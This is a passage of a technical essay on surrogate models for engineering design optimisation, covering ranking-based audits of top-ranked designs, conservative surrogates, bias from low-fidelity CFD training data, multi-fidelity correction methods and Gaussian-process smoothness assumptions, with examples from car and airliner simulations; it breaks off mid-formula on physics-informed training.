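A surrogate only has to rank designs correctly to choose well, so Ma and Zhao derive a criterion based on order. They show that a surrogate's choice is within a tolerance ε of the best design in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε. A single such reversal breaks the guarantee because the pool could consist of only those two designs.

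Nobody can check every pair of designs without simulating them all, so Ma and Zhao let a search use predictions freely to decide what to evaluate next. But they require any conclusion with a statistical guarantee, such as which design is best or what its value is, to rest only on true evaluations. A bad surrogate can then waste evaluations but cannot make the guarantee false.

A program that treats a surrogate's predictions as new measurements can certify the wrong design. Suppose design A has less drag than design B, but the surrogate predicts the opposite. In each round, the program records both predictions as measurements. The averages stay wrong, while the confidence intervals shrink because the number of supposed measurements keeps growing. Eventually the program certifies B as the better design without having run a single simulation.

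For an engineer, a "true evaluation" normally means a simulator run, so the guarantee covers the design's simulated drag and not the real car's.

### Auditing the champions

Testing a surrogate on random designs is an inefficient way to check whether its predictions for top-ranked designs are reliable. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates 1 design in 1,000. A test on 100 random designs would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Yet there is a 63% chance that a pool of 1,000 designs contains at least one that is badly overrated, and in the worst case the surrogate ranks it first.

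Ma and Zhao's champion audit tests the selection process instead:

1. Draw a fresh pool of candidates, as large as the pools in the real search.
2. Let the surrogate choose its champion.
3. Evaluate only the champion, and record whether its prediction was too optimistic by more than a set tolerance.
4. Repeat with new pools.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of champions fail, the engineer needs about 300 rounds without a failure. Getting the same assurance for pools of 1,000 from random tests would take about 300,000 evaluations, because the engineer would have to show that at most 1 design in 100,000 is badly overrated. At the airliner simulator's average GPU use per run, 300 runs would take about 130,000 GPU-hours. That is much less than the 836,000 used for the dataset, but still a lot of computing to check one surrogate.

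A weaker guarantee requires less auditing. If the engineer audits 120 champions and takes the twelfth-worst true value as a floor, then with 95% confidence at most 20% of future champions will fall below it.

Showing that the surrogate is not missing better designs takes far more evaluations. In each round, the team evaluates the champion and one fresh random candidate, then counts how often the candidate is better by more than the tolerance. For pools of 100, guaranteeing that regret exceeds the tolerance at most 10% of the time takes at least 5,990 evaluations, more than three times the number of simulations in the airliner dataset. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do substantially better in the worst case. A design team can therefore realistically check that its champions are as good as predicted, but usually not that they are the best available.

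### Tests with complete ground truth

Measuring regret requires knowing the true value of every candidate. Ma and Zhao used three tasks where this was possible: 1,152 configurations of a gradient-boosting program, 576 configurations of a support-vector classifier, and the 15,625 neural-network architectures in a public benchmark called NAS-Bench-201. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half on a representative training sample and half only on configurations from the worse half of the range. The second case resembles that of a company whose archive contains no design as good as the one it wants.

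They then checked how well different measures ordered the surrogates by the regret of their top-ranked designs in pools of 100. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

| Task | Training sample | Champion audit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | representative | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | worse half | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier | representative | 0.89 | 0.59 |
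| Support-vector classifier | worse half | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Network architectures | representative | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Network architectures | worse half | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The audit's correlations are high because, with enough rounds, it almost directly measures what it is supposed to predict. With a more practical 120 rounds, they fall to between 0.80 and 0.94, still above the correlations for R² in every row. The more useful finding is that R² was a fair guide on the first task but a poor one on the third, and a user could not have known this from the R² value alone.

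Testing a surrogate on random configurations may not show whether it overrates the one it ranks best. On the classifier task, two fits of the same linear model overrated similar shares of random configurations by more than the tolerance, 24.7% and 25.2%. Yet in pools of 1,000, the first fit's top-ranked configuration was never overrated by that much, while the second's always was. The split is this extreme partly because the task has only 576 configurations. A pool of 1,000 draws contains any given configuration 82% of the time, so the top-ranked one is nearly always one of the same few, and the result depends on whether the surrogate happens to overrate those. An audit therefore applies only to the fit it tested, and the engineer must repeat it after retraining the surrogate or changing how the candidates are generated.

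Another experiment on the gradient-boosting task tested the rule about true evaluations. A search that used a good surrogate to propose configurations, and evaluated each one, reached the target quality after 94 evaluations, while random search needed 204. Proposals from a surrogate trained on the worse half were less efficient than random ones for most of the search, but the search still reported true values. When Ma and Zhao used that surrogate to select a configuration without any check, it predicted a score of 0.43, and the true score was 0.34.

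### From configuration problems to physical designs

All three tasks are machine-learning configuration problems, so they do not show how often surrogates of physical simulations fail in this way. The theorems apply wherever their assumptions hold, but the measured failure rates and correlations may differ for physical simulations. The savings are also measured against random search. On the architecture task, an audited surrogate found designs in the top 1% with 25 times fewer evaluations, or 14 times fewer once the evaluations used for training and auditing are spread over 100 designs. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a method such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses each evaluation to decide where to look next, could reduce that advantage.

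The audit also relies on every pool being a fresh random draw from the same source. Many engineering optimisers instead move step by step towards designs with better predictions, so each audit round would have to repeat the whole search from a new random start.

In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for aircraft wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. In each run of one method, the optimiser made 4,096 predictions for wings with 38 shape variables, and the team then tested the 32 wings that the surrogate ranked highest in a physics simulator. None of these wings returned a valid result at low lift, while 26% did at medium lift and 37% at high lift. Feeding the simulated results back into the search raised the share to 77% at both medium and high lift.

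Most failures in the project occurred during meshing, so they do not prove that the wings were aerodynamically bad. Of the 1,913 shapes that failed, 605 could be meshed with different settings. But the surrogate was trained only on simulations that converged, so it could give a high score to a wing that the simulator could not process.

The surrogate clearly overrated some of the wings that did return results. In one search, the predicted ratio rose from 32.76 for the first wing to 35.70 for the second, while the simulated ratio rose only from 32.06 to 33.15. The predicted gain was almost three times the simulated one. But in another search, the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the simulator on three successive wings. These are selected cases and do not show how common either outcome is.

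### Deliberately pessimistic surrogates

One response to the optimizer's curse is to adjust the surrogate to make its predictions deliberately pessimistic. Adding 30 counts to every drag prediction would make disappointment less likely but leave the ranking unchanged. To improve the choice, the penalty must be larger for less certain predictions. Suppose one car has a predicted drag of 280 ± 5 counts and another has 276 ± 14. Adding one standard deviation to each gives 285 and 290, so the engineer would choose the first car instead of the second.

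Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the pessimism into training. Their method starts from known designs and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most improves the current surrogate's prediction. It then trains the surrogate to give lower values to the designs this search finds. For a quantity where higher is better, training minimises

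½ × (mean squared error) + α × (mean prediction for the designs found − mean prediction for the training designs)

The weight α sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the search can still exploit the surrogate's errors, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from the training designs.

On seven design tasks, including robots, proteins and superconductors, this conservative method averaged a normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the same kind of search on an ordinary surrogate. It beat the best training design on all seven tasks, whereas on one robot task the ordinary surrogate led to a design scoring 0.293 when the training data already contained one scoring 0.565. But each score was for the best of 128 proposed designs, picked after evaluation, so it is weak evidence of whether the single top-ranked design was overrated. In three of the tasks, the "true"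 score also came from another learned model.

Pessimism about unfamiliar designs can hinder a search that starts far from a good one. *ROMO* (2023) considers searches that start from mediocre designs and must pass through unfamiliar ones to reach a good result. In these searches, the surrogate has to be accurate along the whole route, and penalizing every unfamiliar design may stop the search from reaching that result.

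Ma and Zhao's tests show that a surrogate trained to predict conservatively can overrate the design it ranks best, and so still needs an audit. They trained surrogates to predict a value that the true value should exceed 80% of the time. On the classifier task, two fits with the same settings overrated 9.0% and 11.6% of random configurations by more than the tolerance. In pools of 100, the first fit's top-ranked designs held up, but the second's fell short 30% of the time. Lower bounds calibrated on random designs failed for up to 99% of top-ranked designs.

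Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, report a more encouraging result. They searched 16,384 wing shapes using the pessimistic end of each prediction interval and excluded shapes too far from the training data. They then chose 20 wings in advance and simulated each at three speeds. Every wing did at least as well as its pessimistic bounds on all three design objectives.

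This setting was favourable because the wings had only six shape variables and a fast, low-fidelity program supplied 150,000 simulations for training, calibration and testing. The team also chose most of the 20 wings to represent different trade-offs, which is less likely to select designs that the surrogate overrates than picking a single winner is. The surrogate's average normalised error was almost the same on the chosen wings (0.0228) as on ordinary test cases (0.0223), so there was little sign of the optimizer's curse for the pessimistic bounds to correct. The team did not run a comparison search using ordinary predictions, so it cannot tell how much the pessimistic bounds helped.

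## How low-fidelity training data limit a surrogate

A champion audit checks a surrogate's top-ranked designs against the simulator, so it cannot reveal when the simulator overestimates a design's performance. Tests on held-out simulations cannot reveal this either.

How much this matters depends on the fidelity of the training data, which varies with the quantity being predicted and the operating conditions. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, give the example of approximating sin(x) by x, which is off by 0.2% at 0.1 radians and by 19% at 1 radian. Similarly, a flow simulator can predict a wing's lift well at low angles of attack and poorly near stall, where the air separates from the wing and lift stops rising.

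### What lowers fidelity

The main compromise in low-fidelity data is often simplified equations. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) simulation models all turbulence, while scale-resolving simulation computes the larger turbulent motions directly but needs much more computation. Other methods need far less computation than RANS. For a high-speed flight vehicle, *Open-Source High-Speed Flight Surrogate Modeling Framework* (Korenyi-Both, Falkiewicz and Jones, 2024) combined 400 RANS simulations with 800 results from simple engineering formulas, whose pressure values ignore friction in the air.

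A coarse mesh adds numerical error, which can be hard to estimate. In *DrivAerRim*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used RANS to simulate 904 wheel-rim designs on the DrivAer, a generic research car. They first compared meshes of 45, 98 and 180 million cells. Compared with the middle mesh, the coarse mesh gave 46 counts less drag and the fine mesh gave 20 counts less. Because the predicted drag rose and then fell as the mesh got finer, an engineer cannot extrapolate these three values to an exact solution.

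Incomplete convergence is another source of error. A steady solver starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the result settles. Xia and colleagues accepted a simulation if its drag varied by no more than 30 counts over the last 500 of 3,000 iterations, and recorded the average. For comparison, drag varied by 217 counts across all 904 rims. A solver can also settle on the wrong flow. Rumsey (2024), in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, reports that some simulations near stall ended with far too much separated flow when they started from a uniform airstream. Starting from the solution at a lower angle of attack sometimes avoided this.

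Scale-resolving simulations fluctuate, so their error also depends on the averaging time. In *DrivAerML*, Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) ran each of 500 car simulations until the 95% confidence interval for average drag was about ±15 counts. Halving that interval would take roughly four times the averaging time.

Finally, the simulated shape may leave out parts that matter. At the second High-Lift Prediction Workshop, most teams that omitted the brackets holding a wing's slats predicted that lift would keep rising well past the real stall angle. A surrogate trained on those predictions would learn the same wrong trend.

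### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Each simulated value in the training data, or label, can be written as

label = true value + b(x) + e

where b(x) is a systematic bias that may depend on the design x, and e is random noise with an average of zero. More data reduce the effect of the noise because a fitted curve averages over many labels. If the engineer fits a polynomial with p coefficients to n labels by least squares, and the polynomial can represent the true response, independent noise with a standard deviation of σ leaves a typical error of

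σ√(p/n)

in the predictions for the training designs. The ±15 counts in DrivAerML correspond to a σ of about 7.5 counts. A linear polynomial in its 16 shape variables has 17 coefficients, so with 500 cars the noise would contribute an error of only 1.4 counts. With 2,000 cars, it would contribute 0.7.

A surrogate reproduces a constant bias in its training data, whether the data cover 500 cars or 500,000. A surrogate that passes exactly through its training data also reproduces the noise, so the engineer should use a type of fit that allows for noise.

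Noise in the test labels makes a surrogate look less accurate than it is. If a surrogate has an RMSE of 9 counts on test labels with independent noise of 7.5 counts, its error against the noise-free values is only √(9² − 7.5²), or about 5 counts. A bias shared by the training and test labels does not appear in the score, so the score understates the surrogate's error.

Some numerical errors are partly noise and partly bias. When a small change of shape makes the meshing program rearrange the cells, the error can jump irregularly from one design to the next. A smooth fit will remove much of that variation. But if the mesh is too coarse, the errors may all have the same sign, and their average will remain in the fit.

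### How bias can reverse a ranking

Suppose car A has a sloping rear window, where the point at which the air separates depends strongly on turbulence. Car B has a squared-off tail, where the air separates at the edge in almost any simulation. Car A's true drag is 20 counts lower than car B's.

| | Car A | Car B | Car with less drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drag coefficient | 0.2800 | 0.2820 | A |
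| With a bias of 110 counts on both | 0.2910 | 0.2930 | A |
| With a bias of 110 counts on A and 70 on B | 0.2910 | 0.2890 | B |

A constant bias would matter if drag had to stay below a limit, but it would not change the ranking. The shape-dependent bias makes B look 20 counts better than A. A surrogate that reproduces the simulator perfectly will therefore rank B first, and running the simulator on both cars will give the same wrong ranking.

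*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) covers both conventional aircraft wing sections and "natural-laminar-flow" sections, whose shape keeps the air near the surface smooth for longer to reduce friction. Its turbulence model makes this air turbulent from almost the front edge unless a transition model is added. Without that addition, the simulation removes the main advantage of the laminar-flow sections, so it should overstate their drag more than it does for conventional sections.

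### Measured errors in car simulations

Xia and colleagues measured how well four turbulence models predict the effect of a design change. They simulated two modifications, closing the openings in the wheel rims and adding deflectors in front of the front wheels, and compared the results with wind-tunnel tests. In the table, one count is 0.0001 of drag coefficient, although car engineers often use the term for 0.001.

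| | Saving from closed rims | Saving from deflectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel | 60 | 70 |
| Realizable k–ε model | 60 | 100 |
| Lag elliptic blending model | 60 | 140 |
| SST k–ω model, modified | 140 | 110 |
| SST k–ω model | 220 | 130 |

All four models predicted that both changes reduce drag, but they differed on which reduces it more. The two SST models predicted a larger reduction from closed rims, and the other two predicted a larger reduction from deflectors. The savings measured in the wind tunnel were too close to rank, since each has an uncertainty of about 14 counts. A surrogate trained on data from any one of these models could therefore rank the two changes with high confidence, even though the ranking comes mostly from the turbulence model.

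The table also shows that a model can be accurate for one design change and poor for another. The lag elliptic blending model matched the measurement for rims but predicted twice the measured saving for deflectors. Xia and colleagues chose the realizable k–ε model for their dataset because it agreed best with the measurements overall. That is sensible, but the best of four models in a small comparison tends to look more accurate than it is, so its errors on other rims may be larger.

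Scale-resolving simulation does not necessarily predict design changes more accurately. Ashton and colleagues validated their method on a notchback DrivAer with a measured drag coefficient of 0.255. The simulation gave 0.274, 190 counts too high. Deflectors reduced drag by 130 counts in the wind tunnel and 70 in the simulation. They also reduced lift slightly in the wind tunnel but increased it in the simulation. The 60-count error in the predicted drag reduction is small enough to pass the test in a United Nations vehicle regulation, but manufacturers aim for errors of 10 to 20 counts.

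Other teams had similar results at the third Automotive CFD Prediction Workshop, where many simulated this car. Every scale-resolving simulation overpredicted drag, and 82% understated the effect of the deflectors. Results from steady solvers also varied considerably. *GPU-accelerated Linear Algebra for Coupled Solvers in Industrial CFD Applications with OpenFOAM* (2024) reports that their drag values were within 10% of the measurements, or about 255 counts, but that lift generally disagreed, especially at the front axle.

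Part of the gap may come from comparing different situations. The simulated car stood on an open road, while the real one stood in a wind tunnel with equipment close behind it. Ashton and colleagues attribute the deviations to such differences, partly because different simulation methods agree with one another, but the methods would also agree if they shared an error. Their early tests with a time step half as long came closer to the measurements under the front of the car, which suggests that some of the error there was numerical.

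### Measured errors in aircraft simulations

The High-Lift Prediction Workshops compare simulations of airliner wings in take-off and landing configurations. High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) describes the fifth workshop, whose first case was a simple wing and fuselage at an angle of 11 degrees. RANS programs that implemented the same turbulence model correctly, used suitable meshes and converged properly agreed on drag to within 5 counts. Across all the RANS results, the range was 40 counts. There were no wind-tunnel data for this case, so even the close agreement does not show that the programs were right.

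Programming differences account for some of this variation. Rumsey reports that only 6 of 19 programs at the third workshop fully matched the reference results for one widely used turbulence model. At the fourth, all but two submissions came acceptably close on a similar test. However, the verified programs still disagreed considerably on the full aircraft, even on finer meshes.

The differences are largest near maximum lift. For the fifth workshop's three more complex configurations, the organisers measured scatter as 2√3 times the standard deviation of the submitted lift coefficients. Near maximum lift, this scatter was between 0.47 and 0.67 for RANS and between 0.06 and 0.19 for the scale-resolving methods. RANS did not have this disadvantage at low angles of attack, where its scatter with flaps extended was below 0.1, compared with about 0.09 to 0.26 for the scale-resolving methods.

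Zauner, Sansica and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM*, likewise found that RANS could not predict the flow correctly near maximum lift, even on large meshes. Their scale-resolving simulations predicted maximum lift to within about 5%, NASA's target for such methods, but needed ten times as much computation. They recommend RANS at lower angles of attack and scale-resolving simulation near stall.

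A simulation can predict lift well but get the flow wrong. According to Rumsey, RANS simulations at the third workshop that gave reasonable lift near stall typically did so by predicting too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the fuselage. A surrogate trained on these flow fields would learn both errors, which may no longer cancel when the wing changes. At the first workshop, the simulations as a group significantly overpredicted the effect of reducing the flap angle from 25 to 20 degrees near maximum lift.

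### Two public car datasets

*DrivAerNet++* (2024) and DrivAerML both provide simulated variants of the DrivAer for training surrogates, but they divide their computing resources differently. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two datasets' specifications, and Xia and colleagues describe how each dataset treats the wheels.

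| | DrivAerNet++ | DrivAerML |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 8,000 | 500 |
| Body types | Fastback, notchback and estate | Notchback |
| Shape variables | 26 | 16 |
| Simulation method | Steady RANS, SST k–ω model | Scale-resolving |
| Mesh cells | About 24 million | About 160 million |
| Wheels | Rotating | Stationary |
| Air speed | 30 m/s | 38.9 m/s |

DrivAerML generally has the higher fidelity for the large separated flows behind a car because it resolves some of their turbulence. Although its simulations require far more computation, its stationary wheels make it less suitable for studying wheel design. DrivAerNet++ has rotating wheels and covers more shapes, but it uses the type of turbulence model that overstated the drag reduction from closed rims by 160 counts in Xia and colleagues' test. It uses a different program and mesh from that test, so its error may differ, but an engineer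 should check for it before drawing conclusions about wheels.

Surrogates' test scores cannot show which dataset is closer to real cars, because each score is measured against a different simulator. Validating simulations of the original car is also weak evidence that simulations of its variants are accurate. DrivAerNet++ compared its simulations of the three body types with wind-tunnel drag values, found good agreement, and assumed that the same settings would work for every shape derived from them. This comparison would reveal a large constant bias, but not how the bias changes across the 26 shape variables.

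### Can a surrogate be better than its simulator?

One of Taylor and colleagues' seven axioms is that a surrogate's fidelity is strictly lower than that of the model that generated its data. They reason that a surrogate learns from a finite number of samples, so it has some error between them, and it cannot contain information that the samples lack. It also discards the physical relationships built into the simulator.

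If fidelity means accuracy, "strictly" is too strong. Taylor and colleagues cite a formula for a polynomial of degree n fitted through n + 1 equally spaced samples of one variable:

maximum error ≤ M hⁿ⁺¹ / [4(n + 1)]

Here h is the spacing and M is the largest absolute value of the response's (n + 1)th derivative. If the simulated response is a polynomial of degree n or lower, M is zero and so is the error. For example, if simulated lift is exactly proportional to angle, two samples are enough for the surrogate to match the simulator.

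A surrogate can be more accurate than a single run of its simulator if the runs contain noise. Fitting a polynomial by least squares, an established technique that Giacomini and Díez review, can filter out much of this noise. In the example with 500 cars, noise contributes 7.5 counts of error to a new simulation but only 1.4 counts to the surrogate. If the polynomial's own approximation error is below about 7 counts, its prediction will typically be closer to the simulator's long-run average than another run would be, but it will still have all of the simulator's bias.

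Removing the bias requires information from another source, such as experiments. If wind-tunnel tests show that a simulator overpredicts drag by about 110 counts on several similar cars, an engineer can subtract 110 counts from the surrogate's predictions and make them more accurate than the simulator's. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) demonstrates methods for combining data sources on the Common Research Model. This airliner shape has extensive wind-tunnel and simulation data, and three Drag Prediction Workshops used it as their test case.

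These examples do not entirely refute the axiom, because Taylor and colleagues treat fidelity as retained information about the real system and warn that accuracy alone can mislead. The engineer added information in both cases, by assuming that drag varies smoothly with shape in the noise example and by taking measurements in the wind-tunnel example. The axiom is defensible if it is limited to a surrogate trained on one simulator with no other information, which cannot contain more information about the real system than that simulator does. Such a surrogate can still happen to be closer to the real value when its own error cancels the simulator's.

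### Correcting a cheap simulator with a few expensive runs

If expensive simulations are too scarce to train a surrogate, an engineer can use them to correct a cheap simulator. In 2000, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a model that many later methods build on:

f_high(x) = ρ f_low(x) + δ(x)

Here f_low and f_high are the outputs of the low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. The factor ρ rescales the low-fidelity output, and the discrepancy δ(x) is the remaining difference. The method reduces the number of high-fidelity runs needed if δ is easier to learn than f_high itself.

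For example, suppose an engineer runs a cheap simulator at three spoiler angles and an expensive one at only the first and last.

| Spoiler angle | Cheap simulator | Expensive simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2,900 counts | 2,800 counts |
| 4° | 2,850 counts | not yet run |
| 8° | 2,950 counts | 2,840 counts |

Between 0° and 8°, drag rises by 50 counts in the low-fidelity simulator and 40 in the high-fidelity one, so ρ is 40/50, or 0.8. If δ is constant, it equals 2,800 − 0.8 × 2,900, or 480 counts. The prediction at 4° is then 0.8 × 2,850 + 480, or 2,760 counts. A straight line through the two high-fidelity results would give 2,820 and miss the dip.

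If the high-fidelity simulator then returns 2,765 counts at 4°, the low-fidelity data have reduced the error from 55 counts to 5. But if it returns 2,830, the dip was an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator, and using its data has increased the error from 10 counts to 70. The first two high-fidelity runs are not enough to distinguish these cases, because two results always determine ρ and a constant δ exactly.

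Kennedy and O'Hagan represent f_low and δ as independent Gaussian processes, which lets δ vary with the design and gives each prediction a variance. For a fixed ρ, this variance is ρ² times the variance of the low-fidelity surrogate plus the variance of δ. If the standard deviations are 5 counts for the low-fidelity surrogate and 6 counts for δ, and ρ is 0.8, the prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.8² × 5² + 6²), or 7.2 counts. This does not include the high-fidelity simulator's bias.

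Wackers, Pehlivan Solak and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptivity and Uncertainty of Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Models for Shape Optimization*, use a simpler form in which ρ is 1, and add a learned correction to a surrogate of the cheap simulator. One of their test problems shows how well this can work:

f_high(x) = (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4)

f_low(x) = f_high(x) − 10(x − 0.5) − 5

The high-fidelity function has a deep valley near x = 0.75, but its difference from the low-fidelity function is a straight line, 10x. Two high-fidelity runs, at x = 0 and x = 1, give differences of 0 and 10, which determine that line exactly. At x = 0.75, the low-fidelity function is −13.5, and adding the correction of 7.5 gives the correct value, −6.0. A straight line through the two high-fidelity results alone would give 12.6.

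### When cheap data help and when they harm

Low-fidelity data are most useful when they correlate strongly with high-fidelity results. If the correlation across a set of designs is r, the best ρ and constant δ leave an error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the high-fidelity results. For cars whose drag has a standard deviation of 100 counts, a correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of 44 counts, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves 14. Even a high correlation may therefore be too low for comparing similar designs.

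A weak correlation can be acceptable if δ changes smoothly and simply, as in the last example. The worst case is a discrepancy that jumps. Near stall, one simulator may predict separated flow while the other still predicts attached flow, and the angle at which they start to disagree may vary with the wing's shape. Learning that boundary could take as many high-fidelity runs as learning lift directly. Noise in the low-fidelity results is another problem. In an airfoil test case, Wackers and colleagues found at least 10% noise in the 145 low-fidelity results, so they developed a way to filter it before fitting.

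Low-fidelity data do the most harm when an engineer mixes them with high-fidelity data without marking which is which. Suppose 450 low-fidelity labels are 110 counts too high and 50 high-fidelity labels are correct, with both groups covering the same designs. A surrogate that treats them all equally will be about 99 counts too high on average. The engineer would do better to discard the low-fidelity labels or learn their bias.

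Before generating a large low-fidelity dataset, the engineer can run both simulators on perhaps ten designs that differ about as much as the designs to be compared later. Plotting the difference δ against each design variable shows whether it follows a simple trend or looks random. Ten designs give only a rough estimate of the correlation between the simulators. If the estimate is 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98 under the usual normal assumptions. A more direct test is to hold back some high-fidelity results and compare how well surrogates trained with and without the low-fidelity data predict them.

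A typical scale-resolving simulation in DrivAerML took about 40 hours on 1,536 cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours, while each of Xia and colleagues' RANS simulations took about 1,440. One scale-resolving run therefore used as much computing time as about 43 RANS runs. A fair test compares surrogates whose training data took the same total computing time, so 430 RANS runs are the better choice only if they improve the predictions more than ten extra scale-resolving runs would.

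### Pretraining on cheap simulations

Neural networks can combine data of different fidelities without an explicit formula for δ. The developer pretrains the network on many low-fidelity simulations, then fine-tunes it, or continues training it, on a few high-fidelity ones. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) pretrains a network on a large dataset of simplified three-dimensional aerodynamic shapes, then fine-tunes it on a small number of high-fidelity samples for the design task. Adjusting only a small part of the network during fine-tuning also gave promising results when there were very few such samples. The drawback is that there is no separate δ to plot, so the engineer has to judge the correction by the network's errors on held-out high-fidelity simulations.

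Developers can also train a surrogate on several fidelities at once. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* mixed coarse-mesh and fine-mesh RANS simulations of airfoils. At an average flow-field error of 2%, this cut the compute needed to generate data by a factor of 2.4 for one network and 2.5 for another. The savings followed the same pattern for lift and drag. However, these simulations differed only in their meshes, so the result does not show that low-fidelity data help as much when the turbulence model also differs. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Scaling Laws of Neural Surrogates in CFD* (2025) cites a study of wind farms that attempted the harder step from RANS to a scale-resolving method.

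Results across different simulators are mixed. Nerrise and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which pretraining across several shapes, conditions and fidelities reduced errors after fine-tuning. But when Nerrise and colleagues transferred networks from DrivAerML to four other vehicle datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons. A team that pretrains on low-fidelity simulations should therefore also train the same network from scratch on the high-fidelity ones, and keep the low-fidelity data only if they improve its predictions.

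## Assumptions built into the surrogate and the simulator

Some of a surrogate's errors come from choices the engineer made before running any simulations. Palar and colleagues note that a surrogate adds its own assumptions to those of the simulator. Held-out tests rarely expose these assumptions, because the test cases usually rest on the same ones.

### Design variables and fixed conditions

Giacomini and Díez note that users define many of a surrogate's input parameters. The surrogate cannot evaluate a shape that those parameters cannot describe. The airliner surrogate's eight variables set only the angles and gaps of the slats and flaps, so searching with it could not show whether a longer flap would be better.

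Features that never change also limit what the engineer can conclude about the ones that do. Suppose the best angle for a car's tail is 2 degrees for every 100 mm of tail length. If every training car has a 300 mm tail, the surrogate will correctly give 6 degrees for those cars, but a car with a 500 mm tail needs 10. Sensitivity indices have the same limitation because they divide the variance only among the variables that varied. The shares account for all of that variance even if the engineer left out the most influential variable.

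Conditions held constant during the simulations are easier to overlook because they do not appear among the surrogate's inputs. Three textbook cases show how large the resulting errors can be:

- **Boundary conditions.** A slender column with both ends clamped buckles at four times the load of the same column with hinged ends. A surrogate trained only on clamped columns will overestimate the strength of a hinged one by a factor of four.
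- **Temperature.** A steel bar that cannot expand develops a stress of about 120 megapascals when it warms by 50 °C. A surrogate trained at a constant temperature leaves this stress out.
- **Speed.** DrivAerNet++ simulates cars at 30 m/s and DrivAerML at 38.9 m/s. If the drag coefficient stays the same, the drag force is 68% higher at the second speed. A surrogate that predicts the coefficient avoids most of this error, whereas one that predicts the force does not.

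The engineer can test a fixed condition by rerunning a few designs with a different value. A uniform shift in the results leaves the ranking of the designs intact, but if the ranking changes, the condition should become an input to the surrogate.

### Smoothness and jumps

A standard Gaussian process uses a stationary kernel, in which the correlation between two designs depends only on the distance between them. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which has a separate length scale for each design variable. The length scale sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. It stays the same over the variable's whole range, so using the surrogate means assuming that the response is equally smooth everywhere.

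Real responses can break this assumption. A thin panel 100 mm wide, hinged along all four edges and compressed lengthwise, buckles into one bulge if it is shorter than about 141 mm. If it is somewhat longer, it buckles into two bulges in opposite directions, and its centre does not deflect. Suppose the bulges are 2 mm high and the engineer simulates the size of the deflection at the centre. Panels 126, 136, 146 and 156 mm long give 2, 2, 0 and 0 mm.

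The engineer then fits a Gaussian process with an assumed mean of 1 mm, a standard deviation of 1 mm and a length scale of 15 mm. With the common squared-exponential kernel, panels that differ by 10 mm have a correlation of 0.8.

| Panel length | True deflection | Prediction | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 mm | 2 mm | 2.40 mm | 0.03 mm |
| 141 mm | jumps from 2 to 0 mm | 1.00 mm | 0.02 mm |
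| 151 mm | 0 mm | −0.40 mm | 0.03 mm |

The prediction overshoots on both sides of the jump by a fifth of the jump's height, and on the lower side it falls below zero, which is impossible for the size of a deflection. The predicted standard deviation is smallest at the jump, where the error is largest, because the standard deviation does not depend on the simulated values.

Shortening the length scale to 4.7 mm reduces the overshoot to 0.08 mm but raises the standard deviation midway between samples to about 0.65 mm. The standard deviation would be similarly large where the response is smooth. A different kernel may help only partly. In tests in *GP-Recipe* (2025), a nonstationary kernel produced smaller oscillations at a discontinuity than the squared-exponential kernel but did not eliminate them.

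Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, give the example of NASA's Langley Glide-Back Booster, whose lift can change sharply with slight changes in re-entry speed, angle of attack or sideslip. They review methods that divide the design space into regions and fit a separate Gaussian process to each. These methods work well with a few variables but require much more computation with many. Their own method uses only the samples near the new design and reduces the influence of those that seem to lie across a jump.

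Another option is to find where the response is sensitive by using a simulation that takes less computation. Lao, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension Bridging for 3D RANS with Neural Network Accelerated Gaussian Functional Regression*, built a kernel from two-dimensional flow simulations. With a suitable two-dimensional model, this kernel needed fewer three-dimensional simulations than standard stationary kernels to reach the same accuracy.

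Sometimes the engineer can avoid the jump by predicting buckling loads instead. The load at which the panel forms one bulge varies smoothly with the panel's length, and so does the load at which it forms two. A separate surrogate for each load would therefore not have to fit a jump, and the lower of the two predicted loads would show whether the panel forms one bulge or two.

### Neural networks and physics-informed training

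Neural networks can also blur jumps, even though they have no explicit length scale. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) describes a network that predicted the airflow around a vehicle whose shock wave moved with the angle of attack. When the network received only ordinary spatial coordinates, it tended to average neighbouring shock positions into a smeared front. Adding an input for position relative to the shock fixed this. A network that predicted values only on the vehicle's surface did not need the extra input.

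Developers can also add known equations to the training. A physics-informed loss has the form

loss = data error + λ × (average squared residual)

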